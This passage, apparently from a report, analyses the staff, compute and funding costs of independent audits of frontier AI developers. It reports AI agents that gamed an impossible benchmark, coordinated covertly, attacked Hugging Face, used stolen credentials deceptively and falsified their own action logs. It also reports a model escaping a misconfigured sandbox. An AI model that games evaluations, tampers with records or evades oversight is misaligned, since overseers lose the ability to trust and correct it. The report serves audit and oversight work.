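The jobs are not equivalent, but judging by these figures, a well-funded auditor can come close to a developer's basic salary. It cannot match the developer's shares, because a non-profit has none to offer, and Anthropic went public in a very large flotation in November 2026. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared social purpose) in January 2026 and now includes equity in its pay, but its shares are much riskier.

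A developer can also try to buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which declined because it thought it could be worth more if it didn't sell. That price is about 70 times what METR raised in six months.

Ford thinks access may draw people to developers even more than pay does, because someone who wants to understand the most advanced systems can see far more of them by working at one. If so, embedded posts with broad access should help auditors recruit, since people in those posts would see some of what a developer's staff see without working for the developer.

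Staff move both ways between AI developers and outside evaluators. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for it, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Apollo Research's 2025 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, listed Mikita Balesni on its evaluations team. He later joined OpenAI and was one of the three employees it dismissed in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in June.

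Some staff moves between organizations do not increase the total number of qualified auditors. For example, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, the staff list of the non-profit Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes Jean-Stanislas Denain as a senior researcher, and Denain is now at METR.

A developer's former employees know where its weak points are likely to be, but they may also have friends there or own its shares. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is neither independent enough nor well enough staffed to restrain Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts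 some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that bind accountants.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would make the shortage worse at first. If METR had to exclude anyone who had recently worked for a developer, or lived with someone who had, from its work with that company, it would have fewer people to send, and they would know less about the company's systems. This is a reason to recruit more widely, but the conflicts can still do harm.

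### What larger budgets could buy

Assembling a team from several organisations is probably the quickest use of new money. Brundage and colleagues suggest both consortia and subcontracting. An auditor could hire a security firm within weeks to attack a developer's defences, because such firms already do this for other clients. Large accounting and consulting firms routinely teach audit methods, so an auditor could quickly find people with those skills too. But few alignment specialists work outside the developers and the organisations that already audit them, so a consortium would mostly rearrange the same people.

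Academics could help part-time. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast, discussed the idea in September 2026 under the name "jury duty for AI researchers".

Own calculation for a pool of 50 academics, each giving one day a week:

- 50 people × 1/5 of their time = 10 staff-years a year
- 10 × $470,000 = $4.7 million a year

The price is probably an overestimate, since professors cost less than METR's staff and their universities already provide their offices. Professors working one day a week could review a developer's risk report, but they would be of little use in a test that has to finish within five days, and the developer would have to trust 50 more people with its secrets.

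Higher salaries could take effect within months. Raising pay by $100,000 for each of METR's 25 listed technical staff would cost $2.5 million a year (own calculation), which METR can afford. The raise might stop some of them from leaving, or persuade a few more people to leave a developer. But METR was already offering up to $503,000 when Barnes described the shortage, and if higher pay drew staff from Apollo Research, the total number of auditors would stay the same.

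Training takes longer, but it is the only option that adds many people with the rarest skills. METR has looked for candidates through the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, where it invited viewers to speed up a small program that runs on an AI chip, or to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. The first task tests engineering, and the second tests an instinct for how a model might cheat.

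Suppose a one-year programme took 40 trainees at half the usual cost of a staff-year, with one full-time mentor for every four.

Own calculation:

- Trainees: 40 × $235,000 = $9.4 million
- Mentors: 10 × $470,000 = $4.7 million
- Total: $14.1 million
- Mentors as a share of current technical staff: 10 ÷ 100 to 10 ÷ 55 = 10% to 18%

The cost is small compared with METR's recent fundraising, and 40 new auditors would enlarge the field by 40% to 73% if they all stayed. The difficulty is that mentoring them would take ten experienced people off audits for a year, just when developers have begun to admit auditors, and the benefit wouldn't appear until the second year. Retired or part-time specialists could do some of the teaching.

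Accreditation could make better use of existing auditors, though it would not directly add any. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities, so that a biologist could qualify for the biological part of an audit without mastering the rest. They also want a non-profit body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. California has made a start with a law, signed in autumn 2026, that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

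A trusted certificate would matter most to newcomers. ModelTalk's summary refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", and as long as developers and governments keep turning to the same organisation, funding a less familiar one may not lead to any audits. The certificate would have to be hard enough to earn that it doesn't produce people who just tick boxes, without taking years and shutting out specialists the field needs now. Brundage and colleagues also suggest legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, which might bring in people now deterred by the risk of a lawsuit.

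### Whether staff or access is the tighter limit

A few years ago the main obstacle was access. In 2024 METR wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on those models had been an informal pilot, and a confidentiality agreement gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. For GPT-4, the team could not retrain the model and never saw the final version. More staff would not have removed either restriction. METR said at the time that expanding this work would depend on whether it could hire successfully, whether companies gave it the necessary access, and whether governments required them to.

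By 2026 companies and governments were asking for more work than METR could do. Barnes, quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, wrote that METR and similar organisations felt "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, and were struggling to build tests fast enough, read and answer developers' safety claims, and carry out all the requested assessments.

Access still limits what the available auditors can find out and publish. In the 11-week study, a larger team would have faced the same redactions, which Anthropic justified by the risk of helping competitors. It also matters when auditors get access. According to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

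METR's list of its work shows that access is uneven. From January to November 2026, it includes eight reviews, tests or attack exercises that each concern one named developer (own count). Six are about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. None is about Google or Meta, although both took part in the joint Frontier Risk Report, or about xAI, which has signed the White House agreement on outside evaluation. Part of the imbalance arises because Anthropic publishes risk reports that invite a review, but METR also had to choose from the companies willing to work with it.

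Whether staff or access limits an audit more therefore depends on the company. At Anthropic the main limit is increasingly staff, because six people cannot read everything they are now allowed to see. At OpenAI the restrictions on documents and interviews would limit a larger team almost as much as the present one. A larger supply of auditors would not help at a developer that admits none, though the developer could no longer claim that nobody qualified is available.

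Access can also grow faster than the number of qualified auditors. A chief executive can grant access in an afternoon, and a legislature can require it from a fixed date, but training an experienced auditor takes years. If every frontier developer granted access in January 2027, most would wait a long time for a full audit team. To avoid that delay, donors and governments that expect access to widen would have to pay for recruitment and training beforehand, and accept that some of the new auditors may have little to audit at first.

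## Computing power, tests and tools

An audit can spend more on compute than on the people who use it. A clear example is the 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a large inquiry whose compute bill is public.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of them noticed that a shared store of software packages let them see one another's activity, and on 8 July one agent turned it into a message board. About 1,200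 agents used the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs and learn from them how the automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI let three investigators onto its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, partly because the first set of records was too narrow. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the message board, including some from the first set. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

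Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to a team of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents sorted messages by type, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to check. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. It also gave them free credits, which is a possible conflict of interest. METR estimated that the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

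Own calculation:

- Compute per investigator per day: $400,000 ÷ (3 people × 6 days) = about $22,000
- Compute per transcript: $400,000 ÷ 1,300 = about $310
- Staff cost, counting only the days on site: 3 people × 6 days ÷ 260 working days × $470,000 = about $33,000
- Staff cost, if all three worked full-time for the four weeks from the agreement to publication: 3 × 4 ÷ 52 × $470,000 = about $108,000

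Compute therefore cost roughly four to twelve times as much as staff. The daily figure is about three times the high estimate of $7,000 a day used earlier for Apollo Research's team.

The reading agents were fast but made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

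A more serious weakness was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Copies of it made up about 5% of the attacking agents, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

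METR replied, in effect, that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Having a second model read everything would have been a useful check, but if it came from another company, OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its unredacted reasoning records. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on machines that OpenAI or the auditor controls. A second reading would roughly double the compute bill to $800,000 (own calculation), and the investigators could concentrate on passages where the two models disagreed.

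### What a routine test costs

Most tests use far less compute than this but still take a lot of preparation. METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff measure a model's time horizon. They first connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and for an unreleased model they also set up access controls. They adjust this software on a small set of practice tasks and then give the model six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all. In theory the attempts take a day, but systems break down or a task turns out to need repair. Staff then use AI and keyword searches to look for attempts in which the model cheated, and several people review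 the suspicious ones. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR does not have the capacity to test every important model. Its published list of results still lacked GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 after the May 2026 update.

The repeated attempts are necessary because a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. If its true pass rate is *p* and it makes *n* attempts, the typical error in the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). If the model passes a task half the time, six attempts give an error of about 20 percentage points, and two attempts give about 35 (own calculation). Errors on different tasks partly cancel out, so a small set of long tasks needs more attempts at each task than a large set of short ones, even though each attempt at a long task costs more.

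In one experiment, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each attempt could use up to $10,000 in compute and operating costs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but closer checks showed that their gains were random noise. An auditor who skipped those checks would have spent less but overstated both models' abilities.

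Own calculation for testing one model, with an assumed price of $10 for a short attempt:

- A set of short tasks: 1,000 attempts × $10 = $10,000
- A set of 50 long tasks at METR's upper limit: 50 tasks × 6 attempts × $10,000 = $3 million
- The same long tasks with only two attempts each: 50 × 2 × $10,000 = $1 million

The software that runs the tests need not add much to the cost of an audit, because UK AISI gives away Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework that METR uses. Keeping old results comparable with new ones is harder. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it remeasured only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results. Some of the others were no longer in service, and some would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to their tools.

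### Longer tasks and human baselines

A test can distinguish between strong models only if it contains tasks that they sometimes fail. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The best score on its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by the spring of 2026.

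METR's tasks became outdated in the same way. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for older models.

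Kinniment and colleagues tried to catch up in their November 2026 update, and they acknowledged in its title that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Models were still improving exponentially on some kinds of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

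Both additions raise costs. To find out how hard a task is, METR normally pays for human baselines: skilled contractors, with about five years' relevant experience on average, attempt it under much the same conditions as the model. METR averages only the successful times, so it pays for failed attempts that do not contribute to the average. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the task:

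Cost of a baseline = number of people × hours per attempt × hourly pay

The table uses $150 an hour, the price METR put on human work in the training experiment, and assumes three people per task.

| Length of task | One task (own calculation) | 50 tasks (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $450 | $22,500 |
| 8 hours | $3,600 | $180,000 |
| 16 hours | $7,200 | $360,000 |
| 40 hours | $18,000 | $900,000 |
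| 160 hours | $72,000 | $3.6 million |

If half the attempts failed, timing three successful attempts at each task would cost twice as much. In METR's earlier results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, as does the cost of a baseline for the longest tasks models can complete. A 160-hour task also occupies a contractor for about a month, and models improve in that time.

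METR can estimate how long a task would take people instead of measuring it. This is much cheaper, but a poor estimate makes the result wrong for every model that attempts the task. Open-ended tasks also cost more because people have to mark the answers, and this expense recurs with each new model, unlike that of a baseline. If marking each attempt took an hour of METR's staff time, 300 attempts would cost about $70,000 per model (own calculation: 300 × $470,000 ÷ 2,000 working hours).

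A method that METR piloted in November avoids some of this expense. METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script for retraining a model, and randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models to help. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. At $150 an hour, 40 participants would cost $48,000 (own calculation: 40 × 8 × $150; the number of participants is an assumption).

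That cost stays the same as models improve, since each person still works for eight hours. But the result only shows how much one model helps people compared with another, so an auditor who wants to know what a model could do unsupervised still needs long tasks.

### Secure rooms, isolated computers and guards

Tests of dangerous abilities need computers that a model cannot escape from. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a mistake by Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular meant to keep a hacking exercise off the internet but configured the system wrongly. The exercise had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. An auditor therefore has to test the isolation before each exercise, which takes time from the engineers who build the tests.

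Auditors also have to protect themselves from attackers. The thieves who stole METR's key in March 2026 used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, 50% more than the whole Hugging Face investigation. They had found a researcher's web application with a faulty login and asked the AI agent inside it for the key. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and produce many strange errors. The credits were also free, so the theft didn't cause any bill to go over budget.

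In May someone warned METR that it was the target of hackers, who apparently wanted money and perhaps access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases, which contained some records from sensitive models by mistake. The attackers interacted with the tool but showed no sign of finding the flaw. METR paid a reward to an independent researcher who found it. While it investigated the attack, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data.

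It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security and bought more help from the security firm Calif. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

Own calculation for the two posts:

- 2 people × $470,000 = $940,000 a year
- Spread over a staff of 50: $940,000 ÷ 50 = about $19,000 per person, or 4% of a staff-year's full cost

The working figure of $470,000 is based partly on METR's 2024 accounts, which predate these hires, so it probably understates what an auditor now needs to spend on security. The same two posts would cost a small auditor more per person, adding $94,000 each, or 20%, for a team of ten.

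An auditor can reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive material with the developer. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the team worked in OpenAI's offices and could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. But an auditor who receives only a summary has to trust the model that wrote it, and the mistakes in the Hugging Face analysis show how much the auditor could miss.

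White-box testing makes the choice harder. If auditors run their private tests on the developer's systems, the developer might see the tests and later train on them. If they move the model to their own systems, they have to guard weights that foreign governments may want to steal, which an organisation of METR's size probably cannot do. A protected computing environment is meant to avoid both problems. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the tests, each in encrypted form. Both parties can check beforehand what software the machine runs, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and UK AISI have taken an early step by trialling comparable software on small models. If five engineers needed two years to make it work for a frontier model, the staff cost would be $4.7 million (own calculation: 5 × 2 × $470,000), and auditors could then use the same design at several developers.

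### Research for the two highest assurance levels

Some of the tools auditors would need for AAL-3 and AAL-4 do not exist yet, such as a reliable way to record how a developer uses its compute.

Software can make such a record tamper-evident by attaching to each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash and all the later ones, so an auditor who keeps a copy of the latest hash each day can detect the alteration. This method cannot detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it, so the measurements have to come from hardware that neither the developer's staff nor its models can easily manipulate.

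The Hugging Face attack shows that models may also tamper with records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents had falsified some recorded actions. The agents had replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR saw only small, obvious trials of the technique but acknowledged it might have missed subtler ones. According to its list of updates, METR published a note in October arguing that companies should treat tools that record AI systems' actions as critical to security.

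A compute record also has to be nearly complete. Consider a developer with 100,000 AI chips, a number chosen only for illustration.

Own calculation:

- Total available in a year: 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 876 million chip-hours
- Unexplained use of 1%: 8.76 million chip-hours
- Equivalent for one month of 730 hours: 8.76 million ÷ 730 = 12,000 chips

An auditor who could account for 99% of this developer's compute still could not rule out a month-long training run on 12,000 chips. To account for compute more precisely, the auditor would have to match the logs with other evidence, such as electricity use and chip purchases, and separate real work from breakdowns and idle time.

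Auditors also need to detect automatically when a model has changed since they examined it. With access to the weights, they can calculate a hash of the whole file, which will change if even one number does. The hash doesn't show whether the servers answering customers are using that file. With black-box access, an auditor can send the same few hundred prompts every day and compare the pattern of answers with earlier ones. But a harmless software update may shift the pattern, and retraining that affects only rare requests may leave it unchanged. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, so a detector with many false alarms would cancel valid findings as well as outdated ones.

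One proposal is for philanthropists, governments and frontier AI developers to fund research and pilot projects to make the two highest levels feasible and affordable. It doesn't specify an amount. A modest version might have four projects: compute records, detection of changed models, protected computing environments, and AI analysis of confidential material.

Own calculation, with assumed team sizes:

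- Research: 4 projects × 8 people × 2 years × $470,000 = about $30 million
- Pilots: 2 one-year company-wide audits, each with the three teams of six described earlier, × $8.5 million = $17 million
- Total over two years: about $47 million

This amount is two-thirds of what METR raised in six months of 2026, so large donors could easily afford it. The figure excludes compute and any redesign of AI chips. If trustworthy records require new chips, the work would cost much more and take years, because developers would have to replace or adapt their existing hardware.

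### Whether automation will make audits cheaper

The Hugging Face inquiry gives some idea of how much time automation can save on a fixed amount of reading. Suppose that the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, that a token is about three-quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute.

Own calculation:

- 1,300 × 2 million × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words
- 1.95 billion ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 130,000 hours
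- 130,000 ÷ 2,000 working hours = 65 staff-years
- 65 × $470,000 = about $31 million

AI agents did the reading for about $400,000, a little over 1% of the $31 million it would have cost to use people, though less reliably. But METR would never have spent $31 million on the inquiry. Without AI, it would probably have read a few dozen transcripts at almost no compute cost, and might have missed the collaboration between hundreds of agents. Automation made the reading much cheaper, but the bill was still large because METR could investigate far more thoroughly.

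The same will probably happen with audits as developers use more AI. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents at once and used $1.3 million of tokens in 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is more than three times what the Hugging Face investigators used. OpenAI's researchers average much less, at $600 a day, but even sampling that work is expensive.

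Own calculation for a developer with 1,000 such researchers (an assumed number), if reading a record costs about as much as producing it:

- Reading 1% of the work: 1,000 people × 250 days × $600 × 1% = $1.5 million a year
- Reading 10%: $15 million a year

The larger sample may be worth the money for an auditor looking for rare but serious misconduct. Extra compute is worth buying if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. For example, spending an extra $400,000 on a second reading model would be justified if it raised the chance of preventing a $100 million loss by more than 0.4 percentage points (own calculation: $400,000 ÷ $100 million). Since the worst harms from frontier AI could be far greater than $100 million, this argument could justify almost unlimited spending on compute.

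In practice, staff time limits how much computing power is useful. At two minutes a page, an investigator would need 33 hours to read a thousand pages of AI analysis. The Hugging Face team found its agents' reports hard to understand and often had to take them on trust. Doubling the computing power without adding staff would give each person more pages to check. Auditors still couldn't safely skip these checks if the models doing the analysis improved, because a more capable model could also mislead its readers more convincingly.

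Automation is more likely to save money on repetitive work with clear answers, such as running the same tests after every update or checking whether a company has changed a model's settings. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated checks for things that change quickly and periodic human review of slower ones, such as a company's safety culture. The savings would let auditors check more often, but some developers might prefer to pay less for the same number of checks.

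A team of six working inside one developer all year would use about $940,000 of tokens at $600 per person per working day (own calculation: 6 × 261 × $600). Two investigations as large as the Hugging Face inquiry would add $800,000, bringing compute to about $1.7 million, on top of $2.82 million in staff costs. These figures exclude human baselines, new tests and extra security. If the same team had to read 10% of the researchers' work in the example above, the compute bill would rise to nearly $17 million, about six times the staff costs.

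## Philanthropic and commercial funding

Donors, investors and AI developers together probably put between $14 million and $44 million a year into technical audits of frontier developers, and $25 million is a reasonable middle figure. Announced sums are much larger. METR's latest pledges, Vals AI's latest investment round and one year of pledges to the safety research group FAR.AI total more than $140 million, but most of that money will pay for several years of work, for research that examines no particular company, or for products that businesses buy.

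Announcements also describe money at different stages. A target is what an organisation hopes to raise. A commitment or pledge is a donor's promise to pay, often over several years, and the organisation can't spend the money until it arrives. Even in a tax filing, an organisation may count a firm promise as income before the donor pays.

### Donations

In 2024, its first full year as a separate non-profit, METR received $13.6 million in contributions, which made up 99.7% of its income, and earned nothing from services, according to ProPublica. It spent $8.2 million that year, and the remaining $5.4 million would cover about eight more months at that rate (own calculation: $5.4 million ÷ $8.2 million × 12).

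METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, in which the non-profit TED gathers wealthy donors to fund a few projects each year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million was for METR to develop tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents and to help companies and governments run those tests. That leaves about $21 million (own calculation), presumably for RAND, which concentrates on the misuse of AI. Some of METR's $17 million may already be included in its 2024 contributions, so adding the two figures could double-count it.

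Donors committed $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. METR plans to spend the money mainly on studying what AI systems can do autonomously, tracking whether AI has begun to improve itself, evaluating the systems that monitor AI agents, assessing risks, and investigating incidents. The last three can be audit work when a developer opens its records. The first two are mostly research, although auditors use the results.

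METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also lists UK AISI, so some of its donated money is public. It does not say how much each supporter gave. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. That rule probably costs METR money, since many of those employees are rich and worried about AI.

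Donations pay for work that has no client. METR has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement, so it had no client to bill. Between March and June 2026, donors also funded the Frontier Risk Report and the release of Hawk, METR's software for running large numbers of tests. METR now gives Hawk away, and at least one government unit uses it. A firm that needed to make a profit would have had good reason to keep the software private.

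AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage lists Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder, formerly Open Philanthropy), the investor Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company among its donors. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-licensed AI auditors, also donated. No donor gave more than half of the money. AVERI is less strict than METR about donors because it accepts money from non-executive employees of frontier developers.

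Most of AVERI's budget goes on standards and policy, but in the summer of 2026 it also ran a pilot evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model. The pilot used a protected computing environment that hid AVERI's test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment for the pilot. Encryption added less than 5% to the compute, and most of the expense was the time people spent negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Google received the results in confidence, but the partners published the method, so other auditors can now use it without paying to develop it again.

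Transluce is funded by donations and earned revenue. In an appeal on the donation site Manifund around the end of 2025, it set a target of $11 million for the year and said that about 20% of its funding was earned. It planned to spend 60% of new money on expanding research, including hiring engineers and increasing its compute budget tenfold, and 15% on evaluating new models and risks of urgent public concern.

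Own calculation for Transluce, if it met its target: $11 million × 15% = $1.65 million a year for evaluations

Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of the total through Manifund. The Manifund page of Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, shows five donations worth $40,250, or 2% of that sum. Larger donors may well have given directly to Transluce, but the gap shows why a fundraising target is poor evidence of income.

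The AI Safety Fund combines company and charitable money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It has raised a little over $10 million, or roughly $3 million a year (own calculation: $10 million ÷ 3.2 years).

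In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was about $455,000 (own calculation: $5 million ÷ 11), close to the cost of one staff-year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants to SecureBio for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and to Apollo Research for ways to detect scheming from a model's visible behaviour. Faculty, which now works inside Anthropic as part of Accenture, received a grant to automate attacks on models' biological safeguards. These projects improve auditing tools, but none is an audit of a developer. The fund will spend its remaining money on narrow research projects.

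FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to double its research staff from 15 to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year and run more workshops. One new team would study ways to verify developers' safety claims, which could help auditors later. Very little of the $30 million is for checking a particular company now. The same is true of the more than $10 million that Epoch AI raised in 2025 for its research on AI trends (Epoch AI, 2026).

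Small grants can still have a visible effect on developers. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge has since given FAR.AI $500,000 to develop manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office. It also gave $200,000 to Apart Research for similar tests and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which is making results from different evaluators easier to compare.

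A few donors support much of this work. Schmidt Sciences funds METR, FAR.AI and the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient Giving funds AVERI and FAR.AI and, under its former name, gave Apollo Research a start-up grant. If either donor cut its spending on AI safety, several organisations would lose money at once. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also doubts that evaluators with such donors are independent of the industry, because some of the donors' wealth comes from investments in AI companies.

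### Investment

Investors expect a profit, so they fund things that an organisation can sell many times. Vals AI raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm a16z led the round, and the other investors were 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, HRT Ventures and Next Ladder Ventures. If the valuation includes the new money, they bought about a tenth of the company (own calculation: $40 million ÷ $400 million).

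*Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Vals AI's revenue had already reached eight times its 2025 total and that its number of customers had doubled. The company's new product, Vals Smith, turns a customer's own code into a test of how well different models can program. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li et al., 2026) explains a16z's interest in similar terms, saying that most users now want to know whether AI is getting better at the work they need it to do.

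Vals AI has begun to measure risks too. It announced an index of AI's ability to improve itself, built with the cloud company CoreWeave, and a new cybersecurity benchmark. Auditors may use such results to decide what to examine, but the results are not audits, so the yearly estimate below excludes Vals AI's $40 million.

Apollo Research keeps its investment and philanthropic funding largely separate. When it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, the venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, with Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others. Apollo Research (2026) did not disclose the amount. The investment is for its products, starting with monitoring coding agents, while philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and some of its research.

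When Apollo Research changed from a non-profit to a company, the new company bought intellectual property from the old non-profit at a price set by outside valuers. The non-profit intends to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, possibly on helping other evaluators. Apollo Research expects growth to bring the larger benefit, because it thinks a non-profit would struggle to meet the demand for its research and evaluations. The effect on audits depends largely on whether the product earns enough to support the rest of the organisation, or takes up the staff and attention that audits need.

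Goodfire also works mainly for customers who build AI, including OpenAI. Its investors fund a research and software business, so the estimate leaves out their money too.

### Fees and compute credits from developers

Developers are the only private funders who pay for a particular audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, compute credits or both, and that this compensation never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation. OpenAI's contract terms let assessors reuse their findings for research but not commercially, and only after OpenAI has approved publication. An auditor therefore can't recover its costs by selling the same findings to an insurer or a bank, as a credit rating agency might.

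Anthropic has two financial arrangements for outside evaluators. It pays Accenture directly, which it justified by the urgency of the work, and it did not tell CNBC how much. METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation. If METR's team of six stays for a year, METR's donors will cover about $2.8 million in staff costs to examine a company that could easily pay for the work itself. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

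Compute credits save auditors a large expense, but they are less useful than cash. An auditor can't pay salaries with them or use one developer's credits to test another developer's models. According to NPR, METR acknowledges that its free tokens give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Like METR, AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers, but it accepts credits from six companies.

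Some of the developers' other spending resembles audit funding but is not committed to audits. Anthropic is giving $5 million to independent researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing. They will produce tests that any developer can use, but they will not inspect Anthropic. Anthropic has also promised some of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund could become a large source of money if the company keeps growing, but nothing yet requires it to pay for audits.

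### The amounts by organisation

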